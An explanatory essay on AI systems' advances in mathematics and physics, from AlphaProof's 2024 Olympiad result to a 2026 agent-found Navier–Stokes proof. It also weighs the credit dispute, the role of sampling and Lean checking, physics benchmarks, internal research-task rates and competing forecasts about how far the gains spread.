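AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, worked entirely in Lean. Its training resembled AlphaZero's. A network proposed steps in a proof, a search explored them, and Lean replaced the game's rules by rejecting invalid steps and recognising a finished proof. On that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems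 into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three.

A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English, kept to the time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. According to Scientific American, these proofs run to several pages and draw on many fields of mathematics. Noam Brown, one of the three researchers behind OpenAI's result, recalls in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that such models struggled with primary-school arithmetic problems only a few years earlier. Brown also wrote at the time of the result that the team had developed techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify.

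AlphaProof and the 2025 models had similar scores, but an observer should expect very different abilities from them. AlphaProof can't write a letter, and its Olympiad result doesn't suggest that it could learn to. Its method could work on other tasks that people can state in Lean, such as proving that a program never crashes. The 2025 models could already do many other things, but their success in mathematics isn't evidence that they learned those things through mathematics, since developers may have trained them separately for each.

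General-purpose models soon moved on to research problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI was trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

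According to the same article, OpenAI researchers had embarrassed themselves the previous October by announcing that GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems. It had found them in published papers that were missing from the website listing the problems. That was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature, so anyone who had raised their estimate of GPT-5's ability to invent proofs because of the announcement had to lower it again.

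### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

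OpenAI's account is unusually detailed about how its system found the proof:

1. On September 1, 2026, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents ran on a new internal model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.
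2. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two saying that flows stay smooth and two that they can break down. Staff gave the two kinds to separate groups.
3. Staff also set some easier problems. One was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. Nearly 100 agents settled a version without an outside force in about 50 hours.
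4. This convinced staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
6. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

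The 10,000 agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) on Navier–Stokes, or about 13 million each. The whole effort used 300 billion. The programmer Simon Willison estimates that the full 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual cost may differ, but its executives also put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

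### The dispute over credit

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They were developing an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had realised that the outside force might be enough to make the equations break down. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on this with language models for about a year, with slow progress until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

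Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about this work. He had put drafts into Codex and asked whether the model had trained on them. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release. It thinks data derived from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. It acknowledges that the pair's work on the forced Euler problem came first.

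The dispute matters here because it concerns outside help. The agents could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, as any mathematician could, so using them takes little away from the result. The rumour helped in a different way, because people spend far more on a problem they believe is within reach. Private drafts in the training data would have been the most serious kind of help, because the model might then have started with much of the argument. The agents' Euler proof counts against that explanation, because it uses no external force and so can't simply repeat Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof, which does.

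Buckmaster also says that OpenAI staff first told him the model had simply received the problem statement, and that he learned of the larger effort only as the conversation went on. Anyone who heard only the first version would have thought the model much more independent than it was.

### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt each

A month later OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and organised the papers into 372 groups. Each group solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

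| | Navier–Stokes, September | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | The open Millennium problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Agents on a successful problem | About 10,000 | Usually one |
| Human direction during the work | Staff moved agents, passed on ideas and supplied the Euler solution | Usually none after the prompt |
| Computing for a success | 130 billion output tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro, on average |
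| Computer-checked proof | Yes | For many of the papers |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the figure of three hours, which covers only the successes. The model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. If a failure uses as much computing as a success, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro with the failures included.

Solving ten open problems in August had also been cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. That is about 30,000 times less than the cost for Navier–Stokes, though the two estimates use the prices of different models.

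### What sampling, checking and choosing contribute

Making many attempts helps only if somebody can recognise a good one. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 10,000 attempts will produce ten on average, but a person who picks one at random still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a correct proof.

Suppose a search produces ten correct proofs and 10,000 wrong ones. A perfect checker accepts only the ten correct proofs. A checker that also accepts 1% of the wrong ones lets through another 100, so an accepted proof has only a 9% chance of being correct. A search that needs more attempts to find a correct proof therefore needs a more reliable checker.

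Experts do not reliably catch errors in proofs written in ordinary prose. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems in the first batch of First Proof, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians compiled to test AI. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, and concluded that it was wrong only after comments from outside mathematicians. In October, it withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, a day after releasing them, Retraction Watch reported. Lean would not have accepted a proof with such an error. For Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in a result that few of them could have read by then.

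People chose the problems in both cases, and mathematicians had already stated them precisely. For Navier–Stokes, staff also decided which easier problem to try and when to abandon the other targets. The choice of problems can make a model look better or worse than it is. Critics had discounted earlier solutions to open problems because few people had ever tried the problems. That may be true of many of the 372, but it can't be true of Navier–Stokes.

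The amount of searching affects the likelihood ratio. Compare a strong model, which solves a typical open problem in 1 attempt out of 10, with a weak one, which needs 1,000:

| Result | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving one problem with one prompt | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of solving one problem in 10,000 checked attempts | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Expected successes on 4,000 problems, one prompt each | 400 | 4 |

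A success with one prompt favours the strong model by 100 to 1, but a success after 10,000 attempts hardly favours either model. The number of problems tried also matters. If OpenAI had tried 4,000 problems, we would expect the weak model to solve four with a single prompt each, however impressive those four successes looked on their own. Four such successes in 372 problems rule out the weak model.

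The Navier–Stokes proof is still good evidence of mathematical ability. The agents shared their ideas instead of working independently, and mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 90 years. A weak model wouldn't solve it once in 1,000 attempts, or probably once in a billion. But the two results support different predictions. The October release indicates what one person can expect from one request on a similar open problem in any branch of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that a laboratory willing to spend millions of dollars might solve another very hard problem, if a computer can check the solution and people can find a promising way to divide up the work. That is closer to method reuse, and the result is weak evidence of what one agent would do alone.

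### Calculations in theoretical physics

The best test of whether success in mathematics goes with success in other research comes from physics, a neighbouring subject. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished problems with definite numerical answers that would be hard to guess, and collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would take considerably longer.

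They ran five agents once on each problem with web search and once without it:

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without web search | Cost of all 50 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

(GLM's cost is at public prices; the researchers paid less through a subscription.)

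Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong at first, but the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. It failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved that problem either.

Chandra's group kept problems that AI could solve, unlike ARC Prize, which looks for tasks that current models find hard. The score of 98% is therefore a fair guide to performance on similar calculations. With only one run, small differences between agents mean little. GLM did better without web search mainly because, when it had search, one sign error spoiled its answers to a series of linked problems.

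The problems are new, but many are close to published work. In one, the agent has to find a quantity called the Page time for a certain kind of black hole. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The agent has to adapt that paper's equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini and GLM, but not Astra, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. This is the kind of error to expect from a system that has found the right paper without following its argument.

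Removing web access made little difference to the models' performance, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. That makes the result weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a new field with no literature, but not of how they would perform in ordinary physics, where the literature will still be available for the next problem.

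The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, and don't infer that the agents are equally good at physics research as a whole. A physicist first has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is still interesting, and the problems they propose tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

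Grading only the final number also leaves the reasoning untested. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, asks for derivations. Its 63 "Reproduce" problems cover published results, and its 43 "Discover" problems change the theoretical conditions. The remaining failures include errors in algebra, as well as missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, which a correct final number doesn't rule out.

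### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without further help, 46% of the AI research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%.

The average covers a wide range. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The same agents attempted both kinds of task, which belonged to the same company and field. Someone who saw only the monitoring results would have badly overestimated the agents' performance on inference code.

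Inference code is easier to check than most research, since engineers can test whether it gives the right output and how fast it runs. So the idea that agents do well where a computer can check the result doesn't explain the gap. The difficulty may come from the size of the existing software or the number of machines that have to work together.

These percentages also depend on what researchers choose to hand over. People tend to give agents work they expect them to manage, which raises the success rate, and to try harder tasks as their confidence grows, which lowers it. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement. It also announces that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.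 People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Easy questions and consistency

Agents that can solve open problems still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions in *Humanity’s First Exam*. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

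The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. The questions came in families of four similar variants. When the models had to be right every time, on repeated tries and across the variants, they averaged 85.8%.

A perfect checker would improve results by roughly the difference between those last two figures. In mathematics, a model that is right on one try out of four can discard the other three because Lean identifies them. There is no such checker for mugs, so every error counts. Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 54% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row, if its errors are independent and it can't detect them.

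The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly's group started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. The results are therefore a better guide to an agent that has to read a screen or a photograph than to one that works on equations.

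### What the advance in mathematics predicts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the advance to spread. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best people at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months, and that by 2030 it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year, he would have said that this was most of a decade away. Progress in areas where a computer can verify the results was a major reason for the change.

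In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel doesn't claim that a model good at mathematics can already do any job. The paper's prediction is about AI research first, and the broader abilities would come from the better systems that this research produces. So the prediction relies much more on method reuse than on transfer from mathematics to a field such as law.

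In parts of AI research, as in mathematics, results can be checked. A researcher can try a new training method, measure the resulting model and keep the change if the score improves. But Lean can check a proof in hours or less, while a large training run may take weeks and be very expensive, so a laboratory can't test 10,000 ideas at full scale and keep the best. If Patel is right, agents should soon be choosing which experiments are worth running, not only running the ones people give them.

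In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect the next results in mathematics to be even more impressive, but expect agents to improve more slowly at tasks such as deciding what to study or running a project for a client whose requirements are unclear. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by its capabilities.

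Chandra and colleagues' impressions of agents' taste in problems fit this view, though they are only impressions. The 2025 Olympiad results fit it less well. People had to grade those proofs, which were in prose, so models can become good at a task that has no automatic checker. Still, a proof is either right or wrong, and experts nearly always agree which, whereas they often disagree about whether a research question is interesting. Inference code is a problem for a simple version of the view, because it is verifiable and the agents were bad at it.

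Success rates over time on open-ended research tasks would best test Patel's view against that of Kapoor and colleagues, if the judges didn't know whether an agent or a person had done the work. OpenAI's 46% can't provide this test because it covers tasks that somebody had already decided were worth doing.

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

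Whether counting solved problems measures progress in mathematics is a question of construct validity. When a person solved a famous problem, the proof usually contained new ideas that other mathematicians could learn and use, so the count was a reasonable measure. A system that searches for a proof and checks it in Lean can solve the problem without anybody learning much. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a machine-written Euler proof in Lean within about a week, but more than two weeks later they were still working to understand it and make it readable.

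The medallists' argument implies that the number of solved problems could rise much faster than mathematicians' understanding, though they don't forecast what AI will be able to do. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt describes an extreme version, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics while mathematical progress stalls, without predicting that this will happen. Mathematicians could start to test the idea by counting how many of the 372 results from October lead to further work that uses their methods, and comparing that with human-proved results of similar importance.
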